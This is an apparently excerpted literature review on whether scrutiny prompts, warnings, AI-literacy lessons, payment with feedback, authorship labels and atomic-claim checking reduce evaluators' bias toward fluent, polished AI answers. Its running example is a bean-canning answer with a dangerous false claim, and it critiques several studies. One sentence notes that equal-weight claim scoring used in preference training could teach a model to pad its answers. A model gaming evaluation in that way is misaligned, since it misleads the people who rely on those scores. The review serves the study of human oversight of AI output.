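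Halo effects are probably difficult to correct because people who mistake the direction of the effect see no bias to correct. Nisbett and Wilson's students thought the instructor's features had caused their dislike, when their dislike had made those features seem worse. An evaluator rating an output on five scales would also have to estimate how much a friendly tone had raised each rating.

### Handwriting, accents and long words

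Marking essays is more like rating AI answers, because graders have to judge the content of a text that may be easy or hard to read. In 1929, James reported that graders gave better marks to essays in clear handwriting than to essays in handwriting that was legible but harder to read. Reber and Greifeneder attribute this mainly to graders mistaking processing fluency for a sign that the essay or its author is good.

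Telling graders to consider only content does not seem to be enough to remove the bias. In older studies of marking, graders given this instruction still gave neat essays higher scores. Reber and Greifeneder report that in a 2010 study by Greifeneder and colleagues, grading became less biased when it was obvious to graders that ease of reading might be influencing their marks.

Greifeneder worked on both the experiments and the review, so the review is not an independent assessment of them. The safest conclusion is that naming legibility weakened its influence, since "less biased" graders may still have been biased. This is still one of the most relevant results for AI outputs, because the ease of reading came from the text itself and the graders had to make a real judgment of its quality.

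Reber and Greifeneder describe a similar success with speech. People find claims less credible when they are spoken in a foreign accent. Lev-Ari and Keysar found that listeners could correct for this once the experimenters pointed out that accents are hard to understand, but only when the accent was mild.

Other warnings have failed. Rhodes and Castel asked people to ignore type size when predicting how well they would remember words, but it still affected their predictions. Reber and Greifeneder suggest that asking people to ignore a feature may be less effective than explaining that the feature, or the ease it produces, can bias their judgment. That would fit the flexible correction model, since telling people to ignore type size gives them no theory of how it affects them. However, the suggestion is based on a comparison of separate experiments, which also differed in their tasks.

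Some people overcorrect when it is obvious why a text is hard to read. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) varied the complexity of texts and found that readers thought the writers of the more complex ones were less intelligent. He then tested a text that was hard to read for an obvious reason unrelated to the writer. Readers relied less on the difficulty when judging the writer, but they overcompensated and became biased in the opposite direction.

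Most of these warnings concern a difficulty that people can notice, such as messy handwriting or an accent. An AI answer is usually easy to read, like the answers before it, so the evaluator may have no reason to think about the prose. She may therefore need a more explicit warning than a grader who is struggling to read an essay.

### Statements that seem true because they are familiar

Research on repetition is more useful here because the bias it studies comes from ease rather than difficulty. People tend to believe a statement more if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the *truth effect*. General scepticism would lower belief in repeated and new statements alike, so a smaller truth effect suggests a negative d.

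Wanting to be right is not enough to remove the effect of repetition. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) cite experiments in which the effect persisted even when people could earn money for accuracy or had advice from a reliable source. This is consistent with the flexible correction model, because a reward gives people a reason to be accurate but doesn't alert them to the influence of repetition.

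In *Unveiling the truth*, Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2017) explained the truth effect to participants and asked them to prevent it. In the first of two experiments, they also advised participants to consider whether they had already seen each statement, but this warning did not significantly reduce the effect. In the second, they added reminders and questions to make sure that participants had understood, and the warning reduced the effect without eliminating it.

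Participants evidently had some control over how they used the feeling of ease, but only once they understood the instruction. An evaluator who clicks past a paragraph about fluency may not understand it. Nadarevic and Ziegler, in *Do warnings eliminate the truth effect for mock tweets*, also count an experiment by Calio and colleagues among those in which a warning reduced but did not remove the truth effect.

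Whether a warning works can depend on when people receive it. Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz (2020) noticed that researchers often tell participants, before they first read the statements, that some are false. In three experiments reported in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, the truth effect was more than twice as large without this warning. The warning still reduced the effect three to six days later. But when participants were not warned until they were about to judge the statements, the warning had no detectable influence.

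This general caution worked even though it didn't mention repetition or ease. It may have led people to question each statement as they read it and later remember some of their doubts. A warning given afterwards could not have done this, because by then people may have had only a sense of familiarity. Petty and colleagues' instruction worked despite coming late, but it named the speaker as a possible source of bias, and the students knew exactly which feeling to discount.

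It is easy to warn evaluators of AI answers before they start. A checkbox after the answer labeled "Did you look for errors?" is more like a late warning. But even an early warning comes too late for many common misconceptions, because evaluators will have met them long before they saw any instructions. For example, someone who has heard for years that people use only 10% of their brains will find the claim familiar in an AI answer.

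### Judging truth at first reading

Another approach is to have people judge whether each statement is true when they first see it. Stump and colleagues describe an experiment by Nadarevic and Erdfelder in which people who did this showed no truth effect ten minutes later, while people who did not do it showed the effect. After a week, the effect also appeared among those who had judged the statements at first.

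The ten-minute result may partly reflect people remembering and repeating their first answers, which would not necessarily mean they had become better at resisting the effect of fluency. Stump and colleagues also think that memory matters more after a short interval and fluency more after a long one. Protection that lasts ten minutes may be enough for an evaluator who reads and scores an answer in one sitting, but it would be less useful to someone who reads an AI report on Monday and relies on it the following week.

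Brashier and colleagues (2020) found that focusing on accuracy from the start could prevent the truth effect, but only if people knew the relevant facts. This seriously limits how much the approach can help people evaluate AI outputs. Asking the evaluator of the bean answer whether the claim about boiling water is true may be enough to make her recall what she knows about botulism, but if she doesn't know about it, she has to guess, and the claim's clear wording may influence her guess.

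### Which instructions worked

The three kinds of instruction help with different conditions for correction. Naming a cue lets people know what to correct for. It reduced the influence of handwriting, a dislikable speaker and, when people understood the warning, repetition, but it also carries the greatest risk of overcorrection. Advising general caution before the first reading reduced the truth effect without requiring people to estimate the size of any bias. Asking people to judge truth at first reading makes them consider substance directly, but it works best when they already have the knowledge to answer.

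These results favour an instruction that evaluators read before they see the answer. For the bean answer, it might be: "Some of these answers contain false claims. The model writes equally well when it is wrong. As you read, mark each factual claim true, false or unsure." The second sentence explains why polish is a poor sign of accuracy, which lessons on how AI works could also teach. The "unsure" option lets evaluators avoid guessing when they lack the knowledge, and it shows which claims someone should look up.

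The instruction deliberately doesn't ask evaluators to lower their scores for polished answers, because nobody can tell them how many points to take off. The right amount differs between evaluators and may be zero for an expert. An accurate answer also shouldn't lose points for being well written.

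## Experiments that prompt people to scrutinise AI outputs

Researchers who study AI advice have often gone beyond warnings and made people complete a step before they can accept the advice. These steps, called cognitive forcing functions, come from fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first one. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos applied the idea to AI-assisted decisions.

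Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) review this work and report that forcing functions reduced overreliance more than showing people the system's explanations did. An explanation can even increase overreliance, because people may take its mere presence as a sign of competence. But people often found the most effective forcing functions frustrating or cumbersome.

Like most researchers after them, Buçinca and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong advice, which doesn't show whether fluency influenced them less. The rating formula explains why. If every output is polished, surface is always 1, and the formula becomes:

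rating = (a + c) + b·substance + (d + e)·scrutiny + f·(substance × scrutiny)

When evaluators are prompted to scrutinise AI outputs, they may accept fewer flawed ones because polish impresses them less or because they have become stricter about everything. The results cannot separate these two effects. An experiment of this kind can still measure whether the prompt makes evaluators give more weight to accuracy.

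### Questioning an AI system's plan

Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing functions on long pieces of writing, which are harder to check than a single recommendation. They recruited 214 people online to complete five writing tasks using output from GPT-4o. After a warm-up, participants analysed product reviews, wrote a persuasive essay, reorganised the minutes of a council meeting and summarised a news article. For each task, they saw the model's proposed plan and a draft that followed it.

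Three of the plans each contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One had a mistaken step, one lacked an essential step and one included irrelevant steps. All the drafts were fluent and coherent.

Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were for use. One group then chose a step in the plan and identified what the model had assumed, either from a list or in their own words. A second group chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and the control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the output again and wrote feedback on it, which the researchers checked for mentions of the planted error.

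People who considered the model's assumptions missed the fewest errors, while those who answered the what-if question missed the most. The difference between these groups was statistically significant (p = .008), and the reported effect size implies a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. But neither group differed significantly from the control group. The assumptions group also wrongly rejected the fewest error-free outputs, but none of the differences on that measure were significant.

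Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance". Their comparison of error rates supports a narrower claim, that it worked better than the what-if prompt. It may also have worked better than no prompt, but the comparison doesn't show this. The tests also appear to treat each person's judgments as independent, which can make a difference look more certain than it is.

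A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, seems to contradict the first. The table shows the order of the groups before adjustment and the adjusted percentages of accurate feedback. The last column shows what those percentages would be if the analysis had accidentally counted inaccurate feedback as accurate.

| Prompt | Rank before adjustment | Reported adjusted accuracy | Adjusted accuracy if the coding was reversed |
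|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 (most accurate) | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 2 | 42% | 58% |
| None | 3 | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 4 (least accurate) | 58% | 42% |

Taken literally, the adjusted analysis shows that the assumptions prompt made people worse at judging the output. Their odds of giving accurate feedback were 0.45 times those of the control group (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.75). Yet Ghosh and colleagues describe the adjusted results as consistent with the unadjusted ones.

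Reversed coding would explain the conflict. The adjusted order is the exact reverse of the unadjusted order. The effect of the tasks is also reversed, since people gave less accurate feedback on tasks with planted errors before adjustment but more accurate feedback after it. The paper's appendix also describes the low figure for the assumptions group as a lower likelihood of judging errors *incorrectly*.

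If the coding was reversed, the odds ratio would be about 2.2 in favour of the assumptions prompt, which would be better evidence than the unadjusted comparison. But Ghosh and colleagues do not mention a reversal, and the appendix has another inconsistency. The odds ratio indicates a significant difference between the assumptions and control groups (p = .002), while a separate comparison of the same groups does not (p = .33). Someone would need to check the data before relying on the adjusted results in either direction.

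Dropout is also a concern. Ghosh and colleagues assigned participants to the groups in rotation and attribute the unequal final sizes to dropout. The control group ended with 60 people and the assumptions group with 45, so at least 14 people, or nearly a quarter, must have left the assumptions group. If the less careful people left, the prompt would look more effective than it was. But the prompt may not have driven them away, because 59 people finished in the group that had to answer both kinds of question.

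Even if the assumptions prompt helped, it may have done so by giving participants information, because GPT-4o listed the possible assumptions behind each step for them. The what-if prompt used a standard template and gave no such information. In this respect, the assumptions prompt resembles the reference book in the invented example of Prompt C, which helped evaluators find errors without reducing the influence of polish.

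Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 other people, who tried both prompts and a version without a prompt. Some had barely looked at the plan or the source material until a prompt made them go back. One participant was unsure how to start checking the analysis of product reviews. The assumptions prompt then led them to notice that the model had assumed it had information the source didn't contain.

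Another participant said the assumptions prompt made them focus on whether the output would be useful, not only on its logic and writing. That change would produce a negative d, but this is only one person's account.

The prompts did not significantly increase participants' reported overall mental effort. Participants rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. A company that chose prompts by asking its staff which felt most useful could therefore pick ones that do little to reduce overreliance.

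### Showing people criticism

A prompt can also supply the criticism instead of asking people to think of it. *It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested "provocations", which are short AI-written critiques. The 24 participants made shortlists, a task like choosing which job applicants to interview, using an AI system that suggested criteria for ranking the options. For some participants, each suggestion came with up to two sentences about its risks, limitations or biases, or about an alternative.

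Drosos and colleagues conclude that the critiques can lead people to think critically about both the suggestions and their own reasoning. People's responses depended on the urgency and importance of the task, their expertise, whether they felt responsible for the result, and whether they could act on the critique. For instance, a warning that a ranking may disadvantage applicants with career breaks is more useful if the person can change the ranking.

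The study was small and mainly examined how people experienced the critiques. Shortlisting also rarely has a single correct answer, so the results do not show whether people became better at telling good suggestions from bad. If they did, it could be because the critiques told them about flaws in the suggestions. That is much more helpful than telling people to look for flaws, but it only works if the system that writes the critiques can identify them.

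Questions may help people scrutinise AI outputs even when they don't point out a flaw. Drosos and colleagues cite work by Danry and colleagues in which people showed better logical discernment when AI explanations were phrased as questions instead of statements. This phrasing also changes the wording of the output, though, so the improvement may not come only from prompting people to think.

### Lessons about how AI works

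A teacher or employer could explain beforehand how language models work and why they make mistakes, instead of adding a prompt to each output. The explanation might give people a reason to discount fluency.

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a short written lesson with 36 Estonian students in their final year of school. One randomly chosen group read about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well, with examples of its mistakes. The control group read only a general introduction. On average, the lesson took 4.3 minutes to read and the introduction took 0.9 minutes.

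The students then worked through eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and Puppart and Aru chose wrong ones that looked trustworthy at first. Students could accept the recommendation or solve the puzzle themselves.

Students who had read the lesson accepted 49% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 56% in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they rejected 37% of the correct ones, compared with 19% in the control group, a significant difference (p = .025). The lesson may have made them more suspicious of ChatGPT without making them better at telling when it was wrong.

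Students who had read the lesson spent about as long deciding whether to use a recommendation as students who had not. Across both groups, students who took longer over wrong recommendations rejected more of them, and the same was true of correct recommendations. This is only a correlation, and students who distrusted ChatGPT may have taken longer because they were trying to solve the puzzles themselves.

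With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a worthwhile reduction in overreliance. Puppart and Aru also cite more encouraging studies. Chiang and Yin found that overreliance fell when a short text warned people that an AI system performs worse on unfamiliar data, and Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute lesson reduced both overreliance and under-reliance. But Puppart and Aru say that the earlier experiments used simulated AI systems. If so, none of those systems was a chatbot that could justify a wrong answer in fluent prose.

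In two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, encouraging people to distrust an AI system's advice did not improve their performance at classifying images and tended to worsen it, according to TRR 318, a German research centre. The participants had good reason to be wary, because the researchers lowered the quality of the advice as the experiments went on.

Practice may help more than an explanation or a call for scepticism. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop at a French school for pupils mostly aged 13 to 15. The researchers explained how language models produce text and why people should not accept fluent answers uncritically. Pupils then worked in groups to predict whether a request would get a good answer, check the answer and improve the request if necessary.

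Two days later, 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Of these pupils, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. Each problem came with a suggested request for the chatbot. Without telling the pupils, the researchers had left important information out of half of these requests, which usually led to poor answers.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used the suggested request when it was complete | 74.4% | 79.2% |
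| Used the suggested request when it was incomplete | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete request | 59.2% | 27.9% |

Pupils who had attended the workshop used fewer incomplete requests than the other group, but their use of complete ones did not differ reliably. The workshop's effect did not differ significantly between the two kinds of request (p = .23), so this pattern suggests better discrimination but does not establish it. Workshop pupils' judgments of whether the chatbot's answers were correct depended significantly more on the quality of the request (p = .012), and their own final answers were modestly better.

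These results suggest a positive f, but the workshop may not be their only cause. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable rather than randomising pupils, so the classes may have differed beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The researchers analysed judgments of the chatbot's answers only when pupils had used the suggested request. Workshop pupils rejected more of the incomplete requests, so the two groups judged slightly different sets of answers.

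The workshop addressed the mistake of trusting an answer because it is fluent, so it might have reduced the influence of fluency on the pupils. But they never saw well-written and badly written versions of the same answer. Any improvement in how they judged the chatbot's answers could have come from thinking about what information it needed, even if good prose still impressed them just as much.

### Payment and feedback

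People may know how to check an answer but not think it is worth the effort. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call accepting an AI system's answer without evaluating it "cognitive surrender". They studied this with seven reasoning questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. A well-known question of this type asks for the price of a ball when a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5.

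In the first experiment, 359 people answered the questions either alone or with the option of consulting a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one to each question, with a short explanation. When the chatbot was wrong, people who consulted it followed its answer 80% of the time. They were also more confident than people without a chatbot, even though the chatbot was wrong on about half the questions.

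The figure of 80% probably overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many would have given the same wrong answer anyway. People without a chatbot got 54% of the questions wrong, while those who could consult one set to give the wrong answer got 69% wrong. The chatbot therefore added about 14 percentage points to the error rate. People consulted it only about half the time, so its effect when they did was probably larger.

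Giving people more time made little difference to how often they followed a chatbot's wrong answers. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some people 30 seconds for each question and others as long as they liked. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 72% of the time with the limit and 75% without it.

The third experiment, with 450 people, produced a clearer improvement. About half the participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. The others received neither the payment nor the feedback. Among people who consulted the chatbot, the paid group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its correct ones.

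The next table compares these results with those from Puppart and Aru's lesson. The discrimination values are approximate because they come from group averages. Shaw and Nave's figures cover only the questions on which people consulted the chatbot.

| | Accepted correct advice | Accepted wrong advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru, no lesson | 81% | 56% | 0.73 |
| Puppart and Aru, lesson | 63% | 49% | 0.37 |
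| Shaw and Nave, no payment or feedback | 88% | 80% | 0.31 |
| Shaw and Nave, payment and feedback | 92% | 58% | 1.22 |

After the lesson, students accepted less correct advice and less wrong advice, and the drop was larger for correct advice. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, payment and feedback led people to reject more wrong advice and accept slightly more correct advice, so f was clearly positive. These people seem to have checked the content more carefully, because if they had only become less impressed by confident answers, they should have trusted the correct answers less too. Tone may also have affected them less, but Shaw and Nave did not vary it.

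Even with payment and feedback, people answered 64% of questions correctly without access to a chatbot, but only 46% when they could consult one that was set to give the wrong answer.

Shaw and Nave did not test payment and feedback separately. Payment had only a modest effect in another experiment, described in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. The model in that experiment was usually wrong on the questions. Offering people money raised their accuracy from 9% to 16%, still below the 27% that people achieved without AI. The questions and models differed from Shaw and Nave's, so comparing the two experiments does not establish how much payment achieves on its own.

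Feedback may have helped by showing people that the chatbot was unreliable. It could also have taught them that these particular questions were tricky, which would be less useful when they evaluated something else. Most people can check the experiment's questions with simple arithmetic, so payment and feedback may help less with answers that evaluators can't check.

Feedback is also harder to provide outside an experiment, because organisations that need evaluators to check outputs don't already know which ones are wrong. They could, however, train evaluators on outputs with known errors before giving them new ones. If the training outputs included fluent wrong answers, this might also teach evaluators that fluency is a poor guide to accuracy.

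### Labels that identify the author

Telling evaluators that an AI system wrote something might make them examine it more carefully, much as a scrutiny prompt would. Experimenters can easily add or change an authorship label without altering the text. But the label may lead evaluators to trust the output more or less, whatever its quality.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) studied education experts who reviewed students' work. The researchers showed each expert a deliberately wrong mark, attributed it to either a person or an AI system, and let the expert revise it. They then measured how far the revised mark remained from an objective rating of the work.

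When the original mark was too harsh, the remaining error was 22% larger if the experts believed the mark came from an AI system. When the mark was too lenient, this belief made no detectable difference, so the experts were not simply more trusting of AI. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh mark made the system seem more capable and responsible, and estimate that these perceptions explain more than half of the effect.

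This matters to professionals who check AI drafts, because a label influenced the experts' corrections despite their expertise. However, the experts were not prompted to examine the mark more carefully, and they were judging a score rather than prose. The experiment is evidence that beliefs about the source can affect how thoroughly people correct an error, but it did not test whether scrutiny reduces the effect of fluency.

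In another experiment, people were more trusting when they thought the author was human. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people to rate the logic of comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. The researchers told some people that a human had written the comments, some that an AI system had, and some that the two had worked together. They told a control group nothing about the author.

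| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

People rated the logic of fallacious comments much more highly when the label said a human was the main author. The labels had little effect on ratings of sound comments, which averaged 3.84. People who thought a human was the main author therefore rated sound comments only about half a point higher than fallacious ones, compared with about 1.3 points higher in the other groups. They also spent about three minutes less on the comments.

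Labelling the comments as AI-written did not make people more critical than giving them no label. Labelling them as human-written made a larger difference, and seems to have made people less careful. Everyone had read a short introduction to logical fallacies, so being told what to look for did not prevent the labels from influencing them. The introduction may have reduced the labels' influence, but Nahar and colleagues could not test this because every group read it.

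The result is one of the better pieces of evidence that an uninformative cue can influence people who know they should be judging an argument's logic. But fluency may be harder to set aside than a label, because an evaluator can cover the author's name but can't assess a text without experiencing how easy it is to read.

### What a direct test would require

None of these experiments varied both the style of the output and whether people were prompted to scrutinise it, so they cannot show whether scrutiny reduces the influence of fluency, a confident tone or flattery. Researchers could test this for fluency by adding a plain version of each draft to Ghosh and colleagues' tasks.

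A study of pleasantness could use the same design. An AI system might give the same correct or incorrect advice with or without a sentence praising the user's judgment. The praise should not endorse the user's conclusion, because that would change the substance of the advice.

These experiments would have to be large, because researchers need to compare the effect of polish with and without the prompt. Suppose a prompt reduces that effect by 12.5 percentage points, as Prompt B did in the invented example. If evaluators accept about half of the outputs overall, researchers would need roughly 2,000 independent judgments for an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. They would need only about 500 to detect an equally large effect of the prompt on overall acceptance. By comparison, Ghosh and colleagues collected 1,070 judgments from 214 people in four groups.

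The table summarises what the researchers varied in each study and why the results leave the question about fluency open.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Clearest result | Why it cannot show less influence of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Forcing functions or AI explanations | Forcing functions reduced overreliance | They measured reliance on advice, not the effect of its style |
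| Ghosh and colleagues | Questions about the plan; presence of errors | The assumptions prompt led to less overreliance than the what-if prompt, but not clearly less than no prompt | All the drafts were fluent |
| Drosos and colleagues | Presence of AI-written critiques | Critiques can lead people to think critically | They did not vary the style of the suggestions |
| Peters and Scharlau, reported by TRR 318 | Encouragement to be sceptical; quality of advice | Scepticism did not improve performance | The task was to classify images, not judge prose |
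| Puppart and Aru | Short lesson; accuracy of advice | Students rejected more correct advice | All the wrong advice looked trustworthy |
| Clerc and colleagues | Workshop; quality of suggested requests | Pupils asked more follow-up questions | They did not vary the style of the answers |
| Shaw and Nave | Payment with feedback; accuracy of advice | People rejected more wrong advice and slightly less correct advice | They did not vary the chatbot's tone |
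| Experiment reported by The Next Web | Payment | Accuracy rose but stayed below the level without AI | It compared accuracy, not responses to different styles |
| Goulas and colleagues | Source label; direction of the error | Experts corrected harsh marks less fully when they thought the marks came from AI | They varied neither fluency nor a scrutiny prompt |
| Nahar and colleagues | Source label; presence of fallacies | People were less critical of fallacies they attributed mainly to humans | They varied neither fluency nor a scrutiny prompt |

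## Rating procedures that direct attention to substance

In most experiments on scrutiny prompts, people still read a whole output and judged it. Other researchers have changed the rating task so that evaluators judge something smaller and more definite than their overall impression of an answer.

Elangovan and colleagues argue that evaluators should check facts one by one instead of rating accuracy on a scale, because the halo effect leads them to mistake fluency for truth. In their position paper, they rely on older psychology to explain the problem and do not test the remedy. The best tests of this approach come from research on summaries, medical answers and machine translation.

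### Checking one claim at a time

To check an answer this way, someone splits it into *atomic claims*, short statements that each make a single point. Evaluators then decide whether each claim is true, and a formula combines their decisions into a score. A warm opening or a tidy layout should affect this score less, because nobody rates how accurate the whole answer seems.

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of rating how faithful 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers were to their sources. Some raters scored each summary as a whole. Others judged each clause as faithful or not, and the researchers averaged these judgments. On a 100-point scale, the typical spread between raters was 14.0 points for whole summaries and 7.8 points for clauses. For the stories alone, the spreads were 18.5 and 6.8 points.

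A smaller spread means raters agreed more, but they could still have agreed on something false. Some of the improvement also comes from how the scores are calculated. Two raters who disagree about one clause in 20 end up only five points apart, while two raters giving an overall score may notice the same faults and still disagree about whether a summary deserves 60 or 80. Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order, so there is no sign that checking clauses corrected a bias towards any of them.

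*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that looks more like a reduced influence of style. Six physicians evaluated answers to 100 questions from real patients. Each question had one answer from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. The evaluators sometimes rated a whole answer and sometimes rated up to six highlighted sentences from an answer. The table shows the average correctness scores, where 1 is the best possible, and the average answer length in tokens (words or parts of words).

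| Author of the answer | Length | Correctness, whole answer | Correctness, by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 106 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 124 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 | 170 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Evaluators rated physicians' answers much lower than the models' when they judged whole answers, but not when they judged sentence by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suggest that greater length and style of presentation had made the models' answers seem more correct. If so, d in the rating formula was negative, because judging by sentence reduced the advantage of a surface feature.

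Length is unlikely to be the full explanation, since Llama's answers were much longer than GPT-4's but scored about the same when evaluators rated whole answers. The evaluators may also have marked the physicians' answers down for omissions, which they couldn't detect from a single sentence. In that case, scoring single sentences hid a real fault instead of removing a bias. Repeating the experiment with the same medical content in both styles could settle this.

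Checking individual sentences improved the physicians' agreement about correctness from 0.74 to about 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement. But their agreement about relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3. That is understandable, because the relevance of a sentence about side effects may depend on what the rest of the answer recommends. The physicians agreed poorly about whether answers communicated risks, whichever method they used.

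The physicians took about 460 seconds per answer when they checked six sentences and 239 seconds when they rated the whole answer. They were equally confident in both sets of ratings, so their confidence did not indicate which method produced more agreement.

### An answer with six claims

The invented answer about preserving green beans shows how claim checking can change a score. An evaluator gave it 75 out of 100 for accuracy, but would have given the same content 60 in plain prose. Suppose the answer makes these six claims:

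1. Fresh, firm beans keep best.
2. You should wash the beans and trim the ends.
3. You should leave about 2.5 centimetres of space at the top of each jar.
4. Half an hour in boiling water makes the jars safe to keep in a cupboard.
5. The lid of a sealed jar does not spring back when you press it.
6. A bulging lid is a sign that the food has spoiled.

Only the fourth claim is false. An evaluator with a reliable guide to preserving food would find that the beans need a pressure canner, which gets hotter than boiling water. She would mark five of the six claims true, regardless of how well the answer was written.

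Now suppose evaluators have no guide. They all accept the true claims, but 60% also accept the fourth claim when the answer is polished, compared with 40% when the answer is plain. The table compares the resulting scores.

| Procedure | Polished | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 75 | 60 |
| Claims checked with a guide | 83 | 83 |
| Claims judged without a guide | 93 | 90 |
| Claims checked with a guide, any dangerous error scores zero | 0 | 0 |

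Without a guide, polish adds only 3 points to the average score, compared with 15 points for the overall rating. But it makes people 20 percentage points more likely to accept the claim that could kill someone. The average effect is small only because polish has no effect on the other five claims.

Even when every claim is checked correctly, the answer scores 83, more than the evaluator who missed the error gave it, because the formula weights the instruction to wash the beans as heavily as the instruction that prevents botulism. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are a simplification. One of Bologna and colleagues' scoring methods treated a whole answer as incorrect if any checked sentence was incorrect. That is sensible for safety advice but harsh on a long history essay with one wrong date.

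Equal weights can also bring back an advantage for longer answers. If the model added 14 true but trivial claims about beans, the answer would score 95 but still contain the same dangerous advice. A developer who used these scores in preference training could teach a model to pad its answers.

Checking only some of the claims saves time and is useful for comparing models over hundreds of answers. Krishna and colleagues found that checking half the clauses produced much the same ranking of summaries as checking all of them, and Bologna and colleagues found that checking three sentences gave similar results to checking six. But someone who checks three random claims from the bean answer has a 50% chance of missing the false one, so a doctor or editor approving a single answer should not rely on a sample.

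### What a list of claims leaves out

Another fault in the bean answer is that it never mentions that beans can contain botulism toxin even when they look and smell normal. The fifth and sixth claims are both true, but together they may suggest that a jar with a flat, firm lid is safe. An evaluator who checked each claim separately could miss this.

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) examines a similar problem in biographies. A model can combine true facts about different people with the same name, so that each claim is supported by some source but the biography describes no real person. The study's fact-checkers therefore also had to work out how many people each text described.

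Evaluators also have to agree on what counts as one claim. "Wash the beans and trim the ends" could be one claim or two, and splitting it would raise the answer's score from 83 to 86. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) point out in *Dissecting Atomic Facts* that researchers have no agreed definition of an atomic fact. In their experiments, people and language models both varied substantially in how many facts they identified in a text and how finely they divided them.

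Splitting a text into claims can also change its meaning. If the original sentence said "acidic fruit", for example, the claim "Use boiling water to preserve fruit" is too broad. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), annotators checked for lost context like this and counted claims that were missing from the list. Two annotators' answers to these questions correlated at 0.74 and 0.58, so people can make such checks with reasonable consistency, though they may not catch every problem.

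### References and search

Evaluators who do not know whether a claim is true need evidence to check it against. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators read a question and a model's full response, inspected possible evidence for each claim, and labelled the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. If a claim was refuted, they marked the incorrect words. This procedure directs attention to whether the evidence supports the claim, which does not depend on how well the response is written.

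Two other annotators later relabelled 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. These annotators received the passage that had settled the original judgment, so their agreement shows that people interpret the same evidence similarly, but finding that evidence may be harder. Checking cost about $7.50 per claim, so the bean answer would cost $45 to check.

Zhang and colleagues tried to spare readers this work. In their experiment, readers rated the accuracy of texts about silk, matcha and quantum computing, some of which came with a panel showing how many claims had been verified, such as "5/5". With the panel, readers rated true texts 8.08 out of 10 and fabricated ones 3.93. Without any label, they did not reliably tell the two apart.

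The panel was always right, however, because the researchers set it themselves. The experiment therefore tested whether people believe a correct verdict, not whether they can use references to reach one. All the fabricated texts with a panel were also about matcha, so the topic may have affected the ratings. When the researchers tested a real automated system on 200 AI answers, it was barely better than chance at identifying those with fabrications. The experiment did not include a wrong panel, which could make a polished falsehood more convincing.

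References can themselves become a surface feature. *Plausibility as Failure* describes a chatbot confirming that a non-existent summit on AI and democracy had taken place. The chatbot cited credible sources on related subjects, but none of them mentioned the summit. An evaluator who counted the references, or only checked that the links worked, would have found nothing wrong.

Highlighting the relevant part of a source may also not help much. Krishna and colleagues found that highlighting passages that seemed to match a summary was useful only when the summary was mostly correct or copied much of its wording from the source. This is probably because a fabricated claim has no matching passage, so the highlighted text may be irrelevant.

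### Marking errors before giving a score

Evaluators can also mark errors in the complete text. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with English-to-German translations. Annotators compared each translation with the original, highlighted every problem and labelled it major or minor. They marked omissions with a special tag. Then, with their marks still visible, they scored the translation from 0 to 100.

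The list of errors should limit the halo effect by giving evaluators something specific to base the score on. A translator who has just marked two changes of meaning will find it harder to give the translation a score of 95 just because it reads well.

Some evidence suggests that evaluators give fluency less weight when they mark errors. In an earlier evaluation of the same translation systems, annotators who gave direct overall scores placed a human translation in the second-best group, while experts who marked errors placed it first. About 60% of the errors they found in the human translation concerned fluency or style, so the annotators who gave overall scores may have penalised awkward wording too heavily. But different people did the two evaluations, and Kocmi and colleagues assumed that the human translation deserved to come first.

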